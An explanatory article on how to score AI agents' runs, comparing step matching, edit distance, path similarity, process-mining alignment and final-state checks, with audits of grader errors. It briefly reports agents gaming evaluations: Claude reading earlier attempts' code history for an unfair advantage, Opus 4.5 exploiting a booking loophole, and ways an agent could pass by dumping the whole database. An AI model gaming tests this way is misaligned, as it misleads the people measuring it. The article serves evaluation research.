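The quantity that Fujikawa and colleagues want to estimate is how much two agents' live runs differ. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average log-ratio of the probabilities that the two agents give to a whole run, taken over runs by one of them. Half of D² times the average run length approximates it, but the recordings may visit different states from the agents' own runs. A number λ between 0 and 1 limits this mismatch, and is 0 when an agent's own runs have the same distribution as the recordings. The mismatch adds an error of at most

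½ · λ · T · ε²

where T is the maximum run length and ε is the largest gap between the two agents' log-probabilities for any action. Under the same assumptions, the true divergence can't exceed ½ · T · ε². So if λ is 0.2, the mismatch alone can shift the estimate by up to a fifth of the largest possible divergence. The probabilities don't reveal λ, and the guarantee is only useful for agents that are already very similar.

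To test less similar agents, the researchers ran eight models on 988 tasks in ALFWorld, the simulated household, and directly measured the divergence for all 28 pairs. The distances ranked the pairs almost correctly (rank correlation 0.95) but overestimated the divergence by a median factor of 7.5, and adding more recordings didn't reduce this error. The method was helped by using recordings of the eight models' own runs. With recordings from only two of the models and a slightly different way of scoring, the correlation was 0.88. The distances are therefore a good guide to which agents are most alike, but they don't reliably measure how much two agents differ.

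The same researchers placed 100 models on such a map, using 500 recorded ALFWorld runs, and predicted each model's live success from the results of its nearest neighbours. These predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with actual success on new ALFWorld tasks, compared with 0.63 for predictions from model size. The average log-probability of the recorded actions, which is the closest measure here to ordinary step accuracy, reached only 0.20. The pattern of probabilities a model assigned to actions in different situations was therefore far more informative than its overall agreement with the recordings. In MiniWoB++, a set of simple web-page tasks, predictions from neighbours were much worse than predictions from size, at 0.28 against 0.64.

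Adding another model to the map takes one pass over 10,388 recorded steps and no new live runs. Predicting that model's success still requires live results from other models. The method also needs the probability a model assigns to any given action, so the researchers could include only models with openly available weights.

### When the order of steps is a rule

In some jobs the order of the steps is part of the task, so the usual objection to step scoring, that it punishes harmless differences, doesn't always hold. The agent in *VAmoS Bench* (2026) answers calls for a fictional bank and must verify the caller's identity before it shares or changes anything. *EVA-Bench* (2026), another test of voice agents, treats skipping a required verification as a policy violation. If the instructions require the caller's confirmation before an action, telling the caller about it afterwards doesn't count.

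In Run B, the agent opens booking ZX1 at step 2 and looks up the customer at step 3. If the airline required agents to identify customers before opening their bookings, this order would be unacceptable, even though the booking ends up on the right flight and the final database is identical to the reference's.

A refund can also look correct when the agent has skipped a required check. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a support desk whose agents must verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy and check eligibility before issuing a refund. The refund function works even if the agent skips the eligibility check. For a full-price refund, the customer then gets the same amount and the same reply as in a correct run, so the fault is visible only in the steps. Such faults may be common. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) found that 27–78% of reported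 successes on τ-bench involved violations.

An agent may also reach the right decision by guessing. *AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) guards against this with a graph that links each action to the checks it depends on. An agent passes only if it made every required check before the action and left the database in the correct state.

This supports enforcing the required order of steps, but a full reference trajectory usually specifies much more. Run A's extra look at the policy breaks no identity rule, yet a strict comparison would still mark it wrong. Mohammadi tried adding a rule that required the tools in a set sequence. It caught all 50 runs where the agent fetched the order again instead of reading the policy, with no false alarms on the scripted correct runs. But it also flagged 27 of 47 real-agent runs that had passed the support desk's eight other rules.

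Averages can also hide a missing check. In a teacher-forced test, an agent that would skip the check and go straight to the refund is marked wrong on that step, then sees a history in which the check was done. If it gets the other five steps of a six-step task right, it still scores 83%. A tester who cares about the check should report that step separately.

### Recovery and unfamiliar states

Li, Bishop and colleagues acknowledge, as Im and colleagues do, that their test gives no credit for recovering from a mistake. Recorded environments are also tidier than live ones. Mind2Web's annotators closed pop-ups and cleared CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block bots, before they began recording. In AndroidControl, the history almost always shows earlier actions succeeding. On a real phone, an action can fail because the screen hasn't finished updating, and the agent then has to notice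 and try again.

The AndroidControl model also has trouble stopping. At 31% of the steps where it should have ended the task, it predicted a scroll instead. A teacher-forced test counts this as one mismatch and ends with the recording. A live agent would continue, and its next action might undo the work or repeat a payment.

Two agents can also have perfect step accuracy, matching the reference at every step, and still behave very differently in situations the reference doesn't include. Suppose a search function returns the wrong customer's booking, which never happened in the recording. One agent might notice the wrong name and stop, while the other moves the booking and charges the fee.

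## The case for aligning whole sequences

A live run shows how an agent behaves in states that the recording never reached. To compare it with a reference, a tester has to decide which steps correspond. Positional matching pairs steps by number, whereas sequence alignment searches for the pairing that leaves the fewest differences between the two runs and penalizes each remaining difference.

### Edit distance

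The simplest alignment score is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other. Both *CostBench* (2025), a test of whether agents find the cheapest plan, and *GRAFT* (2026), a study of how language models plan their use of tools, compare tool calls this way.

*AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking whether agents follow procedures, includes the standard method of calculation. Let E(x, y) be the lowest cost of turning the first x steps of the reference into the first y steps of the run. If either sequence is empty, the cost is the length of the other. Every other value comes from three neighbours:

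E(x, y) = min{ s + E(x−1, y−1), 1 + E(x−1, y), 1 + E(x, y−1) }

The first option pairs the two steps, the second skips a reference step, and the third treats a step in the run as extra. In ordinary edit distance, the pairing penalty s is 0 if the steps are the same and 1 if they differ.

The table compares the first three reference steps (rows) with the first four steps of Run A (columns).

| | (none) | read_policy | get_customer | get_booking ZX1 | search_flights |
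|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| get_customer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| get_booking ZX1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| search_flights | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

In the cell where "get_customer" meets "get_customer", coming from above gives 2 + 1 = 3 and coming from the left gives 1 + 1 = 2. Coming from the upper left gives 1 + 0 = 1, because the two calls are identical. The cell takes the smallest value, 1, which counts the extra policy check. The last three steps of Run A also match the reference, so the value stays at 1 along the diagonal to the bottom right corner, which gives the distance for the whole run.

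| Run | Does the customer get what they asked for? | Edit distance | Divided by the longer sequence's length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 1 | 0.14 |
| B | Yes | 2 | 0.33 |
| C | No | 4 | 0.67 |
| D | Yes, after an undo | 4 | 0.44 |

Run A now has the best score instead of the worst, so alignment does fix the shifted index. But Run C, which moved the wrong booking and charged for it, ties at four edits with Run D, which corrected all its mistakes. Run C needs four substitutions. Run D needs one substitution, for opening the wrong booking, and three insertions, for the wrong change, the undo and the second lookup.

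CostBench and GRAFT divide by the length of the longer sequence, which breaks the tie in Run D's favour. Other reasonable choices favour Run C. AgentLTL, for example, adds only half a point to the distance when the function is right but the arguments differ. Run C's distance then drops to 2, the same as the harmless Run B's, while Run D's is 3.5. AgentLTL converts a distance d into a training reward of e⁻ᵈ, which would be 0.14 for Run C and 0.03 for Run D. An agent trained on this reward alone would get over four times as much reward for never noticing its mistake as for fixing it. The smaller penalty is sensible when an argument is slightly off, but in the booking example the wrong argument is the whole mistake.

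An alignment may correctly measure how much two runs differ without showing where they differ. If an agent charges the same fee twice in a row, the single charge in the reference can pair with either call without changing the measured difference, so either call could be the extra step. Zhang, Hafez and Alanwar (2026), in *Cross-View Correspondence Is a Measurement Intervention*, applied two fixed tie-breaking rules to 1,586 pairs of differing runs from public code and database pipelines. The rules disagreed about when the difference occurred in 55.9% of the pairs. This matters to a tester who wants to know which step to blame, but not to one who needs only the size of the difference.

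### Matching calls with or without their order

Developers' tools often use simpler comparisons. Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents* defines an exact match as the same calls in the same order, which none of the four runs achieves. An in-order match requires all the reference calls in the reference order but allows extra calls, and an any-order match drops the order requirement. Precision is the share of the run's calls that are in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's calls that are in the run.

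| Run | In-order match | Any-order match | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | 6 of 7 | 6 of 6 |
| B | No | Yes | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| C | No | No | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| D | No | Yes | 6 of 9 | 6 of 6 |

Any-order matching gets all four runs right. It accepts Run D because the agent eventually made all six reference calls, including the lookup of ZX1 that it first missed. *M^3-Bench* (2025), a test of agents that work with images as well as text, ignores step numbers so that a correct call can still match after an early mistake. It also rejects using a language model to pair up the calls, partly because such judges tend to favour systems trained like themselves and because long explanations can raise a score even when the tool use is wrong.

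Scoring that ignores order can miss errors. Suppose an agent emails the customer a confirmation before trying to change the booking. It has made all six reference calls, so its recall is 6 of 6 and it passes the any-order match. If the Friday flight fills up in between, the customer has a confirmation for a seat they didn't get. An in-order match would catch this, but it would also reject Run B, where the order made no difference.

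The scores also don't distinguish harmful extra calls from harmless ones. An agent that made the six correct calls and then canceled a stranger's booking would get the same scores as Run A, whose extra call only read the policy. If the agent instead charged the fee twice, its precision would rise to 7 of 7 under Google Cloud's definition, which counts the second charge as correct because that call is in the reference. *AuditKIT* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating models and agents, counts repeated calls separately, which lowers precision to 6 of 7. Its documentation describes such scores as measures of adherence to the reference's structure, not of task success, and adds that a list of calls doesn't show whether the agent used the results.

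The choice of rule is therefore really a statement about the task. LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, offers four modes in its agentevals package, which LangChain's *Agent Evals* describes:

- Strict mode requires the same calls in the same order. LangChain suggests it for cases such as a policy lookup that must come before an authorization.
- Unordered mode requires the same calls in any order, with no extras.
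- Subset mode accepts a run if it contains no calls from outside the reference.
- Superset mode accepts a run if it contains at least the reference calls.

Strict mode rejects all four booking runs. Unordered and subset modes accept only Run B, and superset mode accepts Runs A, B and D. Subset mode limits what an agent may do but doesn't require it to finish the task, so an agent that made no calls would pass.

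These results depend on LangChain's default setting, which treats two calls as equal only if their arguments match. If the tester compared only function names, Run C would pass in every mode. Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) has the same three kinds of match as Google Cloud and defaults to exact matching. According to ADK's *Evaluation Criteria*, any-order matching suits an agent that issues five search queries whose order doesn't matter.

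### Comparing routes through space

In ordinary edit distance, any two different steps are equally different. This is too crude for a robot following directions through a building, which may stray from its path by half a metre or end up on the wrong floor. Navigation researchers can use dynamic time warping (DTW), a method with a long history in speech processing, which measures how far apart the paired points are. It pairs the points r₁, r₂, … of a reference path R with the points q₁, q₂, … of the agent's path Q, keeping both in order, so that the distances δ between paired points add up to as little as possible:

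DTW(R, Q) = min Σ δ(rᵢ, qⱼ)

The two starting points must pair with each other, and so must the two end points. In between, one point can pair with several, so pausing at a reference point adds nothing to the summed distance. Taking smaller steps along the same line does add to it, because each extra point must pair with a reference point some distance away.

Ilharco, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping*, turned this sum into a score between 0 and 1:

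nDTW = exp( −DTW(R, Q) / (|R| · d) )

Here |R| is the number of points in the reference, and d is how close to the goal the agent must stop to succeed, which was 3 metres in the simulated buildings. A second score, SDTW, equals nDTW if the agent succeeds and zero if it doesn't.

For example, suppose a straight reference path has four points 2 metres apart. One agent is 2 metres to the side at the two middle points but still reaches the goal. Its DTW is 0 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 4, so its nDTW is exp(−4/12), or about 0.72, and its SDTW is the same. A second agent follows the path exactly but stops at the second point. The last two reference points have to pair with that stopping point, which is 2 and 4 metres away from them, so the DTW is 6 and the nDTW is 0.61. Its SDTW is zero because it stopped 4 metres short of the goal.

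Ilharco and colleagues checked these scores against human preferences. They generated random paths on a 15-by-15 grid and showed nine raters sets of five, each next to the same reference path. The raters imagined they had told a robot to take the reference path, then ranked the five paths in order of preference for the robot to take. For each pair of scores, the researchers counted the sets in which one matched the raters' rankings better than the other. Leaving out ties, nDTW beat distance from the goal in 254 sets and lost in 9. The closest result was against a score for how much of the reference the agent covered, which nDTW beat by 162 to 46. SDTW beat a score that combined success with edit distance by 213 to 26.

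This evidence is strong but supports only a narrow claim, because the raters read in the question that the person had chosen a path and wanted the robot to take it. That favored a score based on closeness to the path over one based on whether the robot arrived. Some instructions do specify a path, such as a request to go through the lobby and avoid the kitchen, but an airline customer who wants to fly on Friday doesn't care about the order of database lookups.

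The scores can still show a difference that success rates miss. On a set of winding routes, Ilharco and colleagues trained one agent to get closer to the goal and another to raise its nDTW. Both reached the goal on about 29% of routes, but the first had an average nDTW of 26.9% and the second 30.4%. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) lists similarity to a reference path among the main things that navigation scores measure, along with accuracy, efficiency and finding the right target.

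Path similarity needs a second score when several routes are acceptable. In *EmbodiedWorld-200K*, Feng, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that plan movements through video game worlds. They report nDTW together with the distance between the agent's end point and the reference's, because nDTW penalises an agent for reaching the right place by another route, while the end-point distance doesn't show whether the route was direct or erratic. The two measures can rank models differently. InternVL3-8B had a higher nDTW than Gemini-3.5 (63.4 against 60.0), but Gemini-3.5 ended up closer to the reference's end point. Feng and colleagues add that none of their scores covers recovery from errors or actions that change the environment, the two differences between Runs C and D.

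### From token replay to optimal alignments

Researchers in process mining, which studies business processes through the logs of the computer systems that run them, have dealt with a version of the same problem. They compare each logged run with a process model, a map of all the permitted runs. They usually draw the model as a Petri net, in which activities are joined by places that can hold tokens. An activity can occur only if each place leading into it holds a token. It uses up those tokens and puts new ones in the places that follow.

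The older method of comparison is token replay. The software goes through the log one activity at a time and moves the tokens accordingly. If a required token isn't there, the software adds it, counts it as missing and carries on. Berti and van der Aalst, in *Reviving Token-based Replay*, give the resulting score, called fitness, as

f = ½(1 − m/c) + ½(1 − r/p)

where m is the number of missing tokens, c the number consumed, r the number left over at the end and p the number produced. The starting token counts as produced and the final one as consumed.

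Suppose the model is the six reference steps in a line, and the agent sends the confirmation before charging the fee. After the first four steps, the only token is just before the fee. The confirmation needs a token just after the fee, so the software adds one and counts it as missing. After the confirmation, one token is at the end of the line and another is still before the fee. When the agent charges the fee, it uses that second token, and the software finds nothing wrong. One token remains, so m = r = 1, c = p = 7 and the fitness is 6/7, or 0.86. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) explains that a missing token indicates a skipped activity, but this agent did charge the fee, only too late.

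A line like this should never hold more than one token. Each deviation can add another, which leaves the model in a state that no permitted run could reach, and the replay then judges later steps against that state. In a run with many deviations, surplus tokens make forbidden steps look legitimate and raise the fitness. Berti and van der Aalst call this token flooding, and reduce it by removing tokens that the replay can no longer use. Van der Aalst, Adriansyah and van Dongen observe in *Replaying History on Process Models for Conformance Checking and Performance Analysis* that most earlier methods either stopped at the first event that didn't fit or guessed which path the run was on.

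Their alternative, alignment, considers the whole run before deciding anything. The software searches all the runs the model permits for the one that deviates least from the log. RWTH Aachen, the university where van der Aalst's group works, compares token replay to finding a restaurant by looking around at each corner, and alignment to using a map on a phone.

Each step of an alignment is a move in the log, a move in the model or a move in both. Under the standard cost function, a move in both costs 0 if the activities match, and a move in only one costs 1. Pairing two different activities has so high a cost that it never happens, so a substitution becomes a deletion plus an insertion and costs 2. If the reference is the only permitted run, Run A costs 1, Run B 4, Run C 8 and Run D 5.

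That ranking is arguably right, but partly by luck. An agent whose only mistake was charging the fee to ZX7 would have an alignment cost of only 2, half that of Run B's harmless reordering.

A better model solves part of this. If it allows the three lookups in any order but still requires the change, the fee and the confirmation to follow in sequence, Run B gets no penalty, while a run that confirms early still does. Neither any-order nor in-order matching can do both. However, someone has to write those rules or use an algorithm that infers a model from past runs.

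An inferred model can be too loose. Van der Aalst and colleagues compare four models of a process for reimbursing customers, using a log of 1,391 cases. One model allows nearly any sequence, including a request with five decisions in a row, and it has a perfect fitness of 1 because every case fits. Another allows only the most common sequence. Fewer than a third of the cases follow that sequence from start to finish, but the model's fitness is 0.8 because most cases share most of their steps. An average alignment score can therefore be fairly high even when most runs break the rules somewhere.

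### Who sets the costs, and what they take to compute

The standard costs are only a default. Van der Aalst and colleagues note that skipping a payment may deserve a much higher cost than skipping a minor check, and that similar activities can be partly interchangeable. In their example, a clerk can examine a request thoroughly or casually, and they suggest a cost of 0.8 for doing one in place of the other. Someone who knows the business has to choose that number, because the log doesn't determine it. A different choice can change which permitted run is closest, and therefore which deviations are listed.

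An edit distance between two sequences is quick to compute. The table for two 50-step runs has about 2,600 cells. Aligning a run with a process model can be far harder, because the model may allow an enormous number of runs. Schwanen and van der Aalst (2026) prove in *Computational Complexity of Alignments* that the problem is NP-complete even for some simple kinds of model, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. For one widely used class of Petri nets it is PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder still. The problem becomes tractable under certain restrictions, such as a fixed limit on the number of tokens the model can hold at once.

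In practice, alignment often takes only modest extra time. Berti and van der Aalst timed alignment and token replay on six real logs and found token replay about five times faster on average. On a log of 150,370 road traffic cases, token replay took roughly 1 second and alignment took 5.5. Most agent tasks are short by comparison, so writing a good model and setting its penalties for deviations is probably the bigger obstacle.

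Many of these methods also look at one run at a time, and *In System Alignments we Trust! Explainable Alignments via Projections* (2025) criticises them for missing interactions between cases. For example, two agents might sell the same last seat on a flight, even though each run matches its reference perfectly.

### Costs that depend on the state

All the tool-call scores described so far assume that a tester can decide how much to penalize a differing step without knowing the state in which the agent took it. This assumption does little harm in navigation, where an agent's position is most of its state and DTW compares positions directly. It does no harm when the distance is zero and every function is deterministic, as in τ-bench's airline domain, because the run must then end in the same state as the reference.

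For other runs of tool calls, the assumption is doubtful. *Which Successes Make Good References?* (2026) uses alignment during training to choose which successful run to set beside a failed one. It acknowledges that comparing the states the two runs passed through would be ideal, but it compares actions because those states are partly hidden. Actions are a reasonable stand-in here because choosing a similar example requires only a rough ranking, but deciding whether a run was acceptable requires more than a rough ranking.

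Suppose the agent in run D had noticed its mistake and changed ZX1 correctly, but had skipped the undo and left ZX7 on the Friday flight. Its edit distance would fall from 4 to 3, its precision would rise from 6 of 9 to 6 of 8, and its recall would stay at 6 of 6. The agent would score better by leaving in place a change that nobody asked for.

Penalizing writes more than lookups doesn't help, because the undo is itself a write, so its penalty would grow too. The tester could remove the penalty for undos, but then an agent could change ZX1 correctly, undo the change, charge the fee and send the confirmation without any penalty, and the customer would have paid for a change they didn't get. The tester could instead remove the penalty only for undoing changes to ZX7, but that is right only if the agent had just changed ZX7 by mistake. Otherwise, the same call might reverse a change that ZX7's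 owner had asked for the day before.

Goldberg and Nivre's dynamic oracle avoids this difficulty in parsing. An airline's tester has no such oracle but can check the database to see which flight ZX7 is on.

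## The case for checking the result and the final state

After the run, a tester can look up ZX7's flight with one query, and the answer doesn't depend on how many steps the agent took or in what order. A tester who scores only the final state doesn't have to match the agent's steps to those of a recording, so an early divergence can't distort later comparisons.

In its January 2026 guide, Anthropic says it is often better to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took". It describes checking for particular tool calls in the right order as a "common instinct" but "too rigid", because agents "regularly find valid approaches that eval designers didn't anticipate".

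The objection is only to requiring a fixed order of calls, so a test can still check which calls the agent made. Anthropic's sample test for a refund agent requires three calls, which verify the customer's identity, issue a refund of at most $100 and send a confirmation. Its sample test for a coding agent requires the agent to read a file, edit a file and run the tests. Anthropic specifies no order for either, and says it included so many checks partly to show the range available.

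### Outcome checks and state checks

An outcome check judges something the agent hands over, such as an answer or a piece of code. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, the agent writes a patch for a real software problem, and the patch passes if it makes the project's failing tests succeed without breaking the others. A state check examines what the agent leaves in the environment, such as files, database records or an open page. Anthropic calls this final state the "outcome".

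Only a check of the final state would catch an agent that reported a change it hadn't made. But when a customer asks what a change would cost, the test has to check the reply, because quoting a price doesn't alter the database. Tests of customer-service agents therefore often check both the reply and the final state.

### Checking the airline's database

τ-bench's check has four steps:

1. The tester restores the database to its starting contents.
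2. The agent talks to the simulated customer and calls functions until the conversation ends.
3. The tester restores the starting contents again and executes the reference's actions, which produces the goal state.
4. The tester compares the agent's final database with the goal state and searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer needed.

Yao and colleagues write the score as

r = r_action × r_output

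The first factor is 1 if the two databases are identical, and the second is 1 if the messages contain all the required text. Each is 0 otherwise, so a run passes only if it meets both conditions.

This method still needs a reference, but uses only its effects. Lookups don't change the database, so the agent can make any number of them in any order. The table applies the check to the four booking runs, assuming that the database also records fees and emails.

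| | Goal state | Run A | Run B | Run C | Run D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZX1's flight | Friday | Friday | Friday | Original | Friday |
| ZX7's flight | Original | Original | Original | Friday | Original |
| Fee charged for | ZX1 | ZX1 | ZX1 | ZX7 | ZX1 |
| Confirmation sent for | ZX1 | ZX1 | ZX1 | ZX7 | ZX1 |
| Verdict | | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |

These verdicts match the customer's. The check also correctly fails the variant of Run D in which the agent skips the undo, because ZX7 is still on the Friday flight. That variant scored better than the original on edit distance. Yao and colleagues concede that passing may not be enough for success, since an agent could make the right change without the customer's consent.

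Resetting the environment between runs is essential. *Surfer 2* (2025) warns that results on WebArena, a test on simulated websites, can depend on what earlier runs left behind. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the history of code changes from previous attempts.

Because one check works for any route, testers can repeat a task and measure how reliable an agent is. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that all of k attempts succeed. If an agent passes c of n attempts at a task, the estimate is

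pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. An agent that passes 6 of 8 attempts has a pass^2 of 15/28, or 0.54. On τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o passed about 61% of single attempts but had a pass^8 of only about 25%. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would be about 2%, so the agent must have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others.

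### Other ways to define the right state

A tester can also state what must be true at the end without replaying a reference. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) do this in *τ²-Bench* for a telephone company's support desk. They build each task from functions that create a problem, such as turning on airplane mode, functions that solve it, and assertions about the final state, such as that the phone has service. An agent can pass by any route that restores service. The researchers combined these parts into 2,285 tasks and used software to confirm that each task's solution satisfied its assertions and that the problem remained until every part of the solution was in place.

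*AndroidWorld* (2024) applies the idea to phones. Its checks read the phone's files, settings and app databases, and look for new or deleted rows. They examine the screen only where reading the state is impractical, because an app's underlying data is more stable than its appearance. According to *MAPLE* (2026), AndroidWorld has 116 tasks in 20 apps and fills in details such as names and phone numbers at random. A recorded run would fit only one version of a task, but the check can use whatever name the task contains. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) notes that a fixed phone image makes resets reliable, but that no automatic process confirms in advance that every random version can be completed. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) has since reported a score of 100% on the benchmark.

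*WebArena* (2023) defines its score as a function of all the agent's actions and all the states along the way, for example to verify that an order exists. Its actual checks are narrower, and *WebChoreArena* (2025), which reuses them, lists three: one compares the agent's answer with the correct one, one compares the final web address with the expected one, and one reads chosen elements of the page after the agent has acted.

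The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) checks the state more often. It is meant to test everything from single calls to long tasks (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025). To save time, it judges calls by their structure where possible, without running the tools. For conversations of several turns, Liu and Han (2026) explain in *Asking Earns Nothing* that the scorer runs the agent's calls and the reference's calls in two separate simulated worlds. After every turn, the worlds must match, and the agent must have obtained every result that the reference obtained. The agent also fails if it makes no call in a turn where the reference makes one.

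Such frequent checks make the route matter again. Suppose the customer asks for the flight change in one message and approves the fee in the next. The agent in Run D passes if it undoes its mistake before the second message but fails if it does so afterwards, even though the final database is the same. Liu and Han note that an agent also fails if it finishes work a turn early. BFCL also requires the results of some lookups, so an agent that changed ZX1 correctly without looking up the customer would pass τ-bench's check but fail BFCL's.

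### Where the check itself goes wrong

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, recommend that a state check accept every end state a successful agent could reach, cover parts of the environment the agent should leave alone, and require a change too complex to happen by accident. Existing tests don't fully meet any of these recommendations.

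If two Friday flights cost the same and the customer has no preference, the reference will contain only one of them, and τ-bench's check would fail an agent that booked the other. Yao and colleagues therefore worded the customer's instructions to allow only one result. They also ran each retail task more than 40 times and inspected those with low success rates. These precautions can't cover every case. Opus 4.5 "failed" its booking task in τ²-bench because it used the loophole, which nobody had planned for, though an airline might not want its agents to use loopholes anyway.

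The choice of fields also matters. A tester who checked only ZX1 would pass an agent that left ZX7 on the wrong flight. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) reports that AppWorld, in which agents write programs to operate nine apps, guards against this with separate tests for unintended changes. But comparing every field can be too strict. If the airline's database stored the time of each booking's last change, this comparison would fail Run D because undoing the change to ZX7 would leave a new time on that booking. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) found BFCL runs that failed over punctuation or irrelevant fields.

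An unchanged database can be the right result, for instance when a customer asks for a ticket change that the policy forbids. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that did nothing would pass 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks for this reason, more than a GPT-4o agent did. The check can't distinguish an agent that read the policy and refused from one that never replied.

Asking the user a question doesn't change the database either. In two of BFCL's four categories of conversation, the agent lacks a function or a detail in one turn and should ask for it. The reference contains no call for that turn, so the scorer skips it. Liu and Han paired 223 of these incomplete requests with complete versions and measured how well seven models could tell when to act and when to hold back. GPT-5.4 was the most accurate, at 80.7%, but ranked sixth under the leaderboard's own scoring of the incomplete items.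 Telling it to act without asking raised its official score by 13.5 to 23.5 points, depending on the category, but didn't detectably change the accuracy of its decisions.

Outcome checks often fail because of formatting. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research, Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. An Anthropic researcher found that the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some results varied too much to reproduce exactly. After Anthropic fixed these problems and gave the model a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%. Anthropic doesn't report how much of the rise came from the harness, so the full 53-point gain can't be attributed to grading errors. The guide also describes a test by the evaluator METR that told agents to reach a certain score but passed them only if they exceeded it, so Claude lost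 points for following the instructions.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) points out that with looser matching, each extra wording a grader accepts is also a new way for a wrong answer to pass. Some τ-bench tasks require only that certain text appear somewhere in the agent's messages, and Zhu and colleagues show that an agent could pass them by printing the entire database.

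If the reference is wrong, replaying it makes its mistakes part of the goal. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) traces several such errors. Vaghasiya and colleagues describe a customer who wanted to cancel two flight reservations and know the total cost of the others. The agent made all the right changes and correctly answered $708, but failed because the expected total, $1,628, included the reservations the customer was cancelling. *Surfer 2*'s developers corrected 71 faulty WebArena tasks by hand. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) uses a later release, WebArena-Verified, which has versioned data and audited tasks and answers.

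A correct check can also go out of date. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to real websites had broken 13 of 46 tasks in the web-browser section of OSWorld, a test of agents on desktop computers. This lowered one agent's score on that section by 28 points.

### How often graders are wrong

Several groups have compared graders' verdicts with their own reading of the runs. Vaghasiya and colleagues had three experts review 496 tasks from four benchmarks. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used two AI models and two groups of people to review 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) reviewed every failure of GPT-5.5 on 165 web tasks in four settings.

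| Audit | Runs reviewed | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Vaghasiya and colleagues | 200 on BFCL | 20.0% |
| Vaghasiya and colleagues | 112 on τ²-bench (retail) | 9.8% |
| Dong and colleagues | 57 failures on OSWorld | 17.5% |
| Dong and colleagues | 23 failures on WebArena | 21.7% |
| Dong and colleagues | 24 failures on WorkArena | 0% |
| Gan and colleagues | 114–122 failures per setting on WebArena-Lite | 8–11% |

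Dong and colleagues' figures include broken tasks as well as correct runs that the grader rejected. The two audits of WebArena tasks don't necessarily conflict, because the 21.7% comes from only 23 runs and the true rate could be as low as about 10%. Gan and colleagues' corrections raised the model's success rate by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points, but the highest corrected rate was only 38%, so most failures were real.

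WorkArena's checks read specific records and fields in business software, while the errors Dong and colleagues found in WebArena came from matching answers. This suggests that checking records is more reliable than matching text, although WorkArena's zero errors in 24 runs are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 12%. OSWorld's checks also read the state, but they still rejected 8 valid solutions.

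These rates mostly describe correct runs that were marked as failures. Dong and colleagues and Gan and colleagues looked only at failed runs, so they couldn't find wrong runs that passed, and their corrections could only raise scores. Vaghasiya and colleagues looked at both passing and failing runs. On τ²-bench, they found eight correct runs that failed and three wrong runs that passed, including one in which the agent transferred the customer to a human without making the requested returns.

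Their audit needs some caution, because they use it to promote their own benchmark and tested only one agent on each of the other benchmarks. They also mislabel the $1,628 flight example as retail. Still, their results give little reason to replace fixed checks with AI judges. On two benchmarks that rely on AI judges, 13.5% and 30.5% of verdicts were wrong.

Even a sound check can produce a bad score if the software around it fails. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) examined τ-bench results on HAL, a public leaderboard. A general-purpose agent trailed one built for the benchmark by 13 points on airline tasks that involve the database. But τ-bench grades a run only when the conversation formally ends, and the general-purpose agent often stopped without formally ending it. The grader had scored only 51% of the agent's runs, and HAL had recorded the rest as failures.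 When Liu graded them all, the agent's accuracy rose from 30% to 43% and the gap closed. Most of the gain came from tasks that an agent can pass by leaving the database unchanged, but accuracy on tasks that require a change also rose, from 28% to 33%.

Liu also found that τ-bench replays the reference in the same environment object that the agent used. This adds the reference's actions to the list of the agent's own, and 68% of HAL's 2,334 airline records contain them. In 58 records, the agent called no function, but the record shows the complete reference sequence. Scoring those records step by step would credit the agents with matching actions they never took. HAL's maintainers confirmed the errors and added warnings within five weeks.

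Graders change as well. τ²-bench's developers revised the criteria for 14 of its 50 airline tasks. When Liu applied the revised criteria to 800 older runs, 77 verdicts flipped and two models swapped places in the ranking. In the telephone tasks, a fault in the regrading software left out the customer's actions and lowered four scores by 59 to 82 points without an error message. Since version 2.0.0, the developers have kept old and new results on separate leaderboards.

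Anthropic's remedy is to read some of the transcripts before trusting a score, because a transcript can show whether the agent made a real mistake or the grader rejected a valid solution. Anthropic also treats a task that no agent passes as probably broken, and recommends writing a reference solution for every task to prove that the task is solvable and that the grader accepts a correct result.

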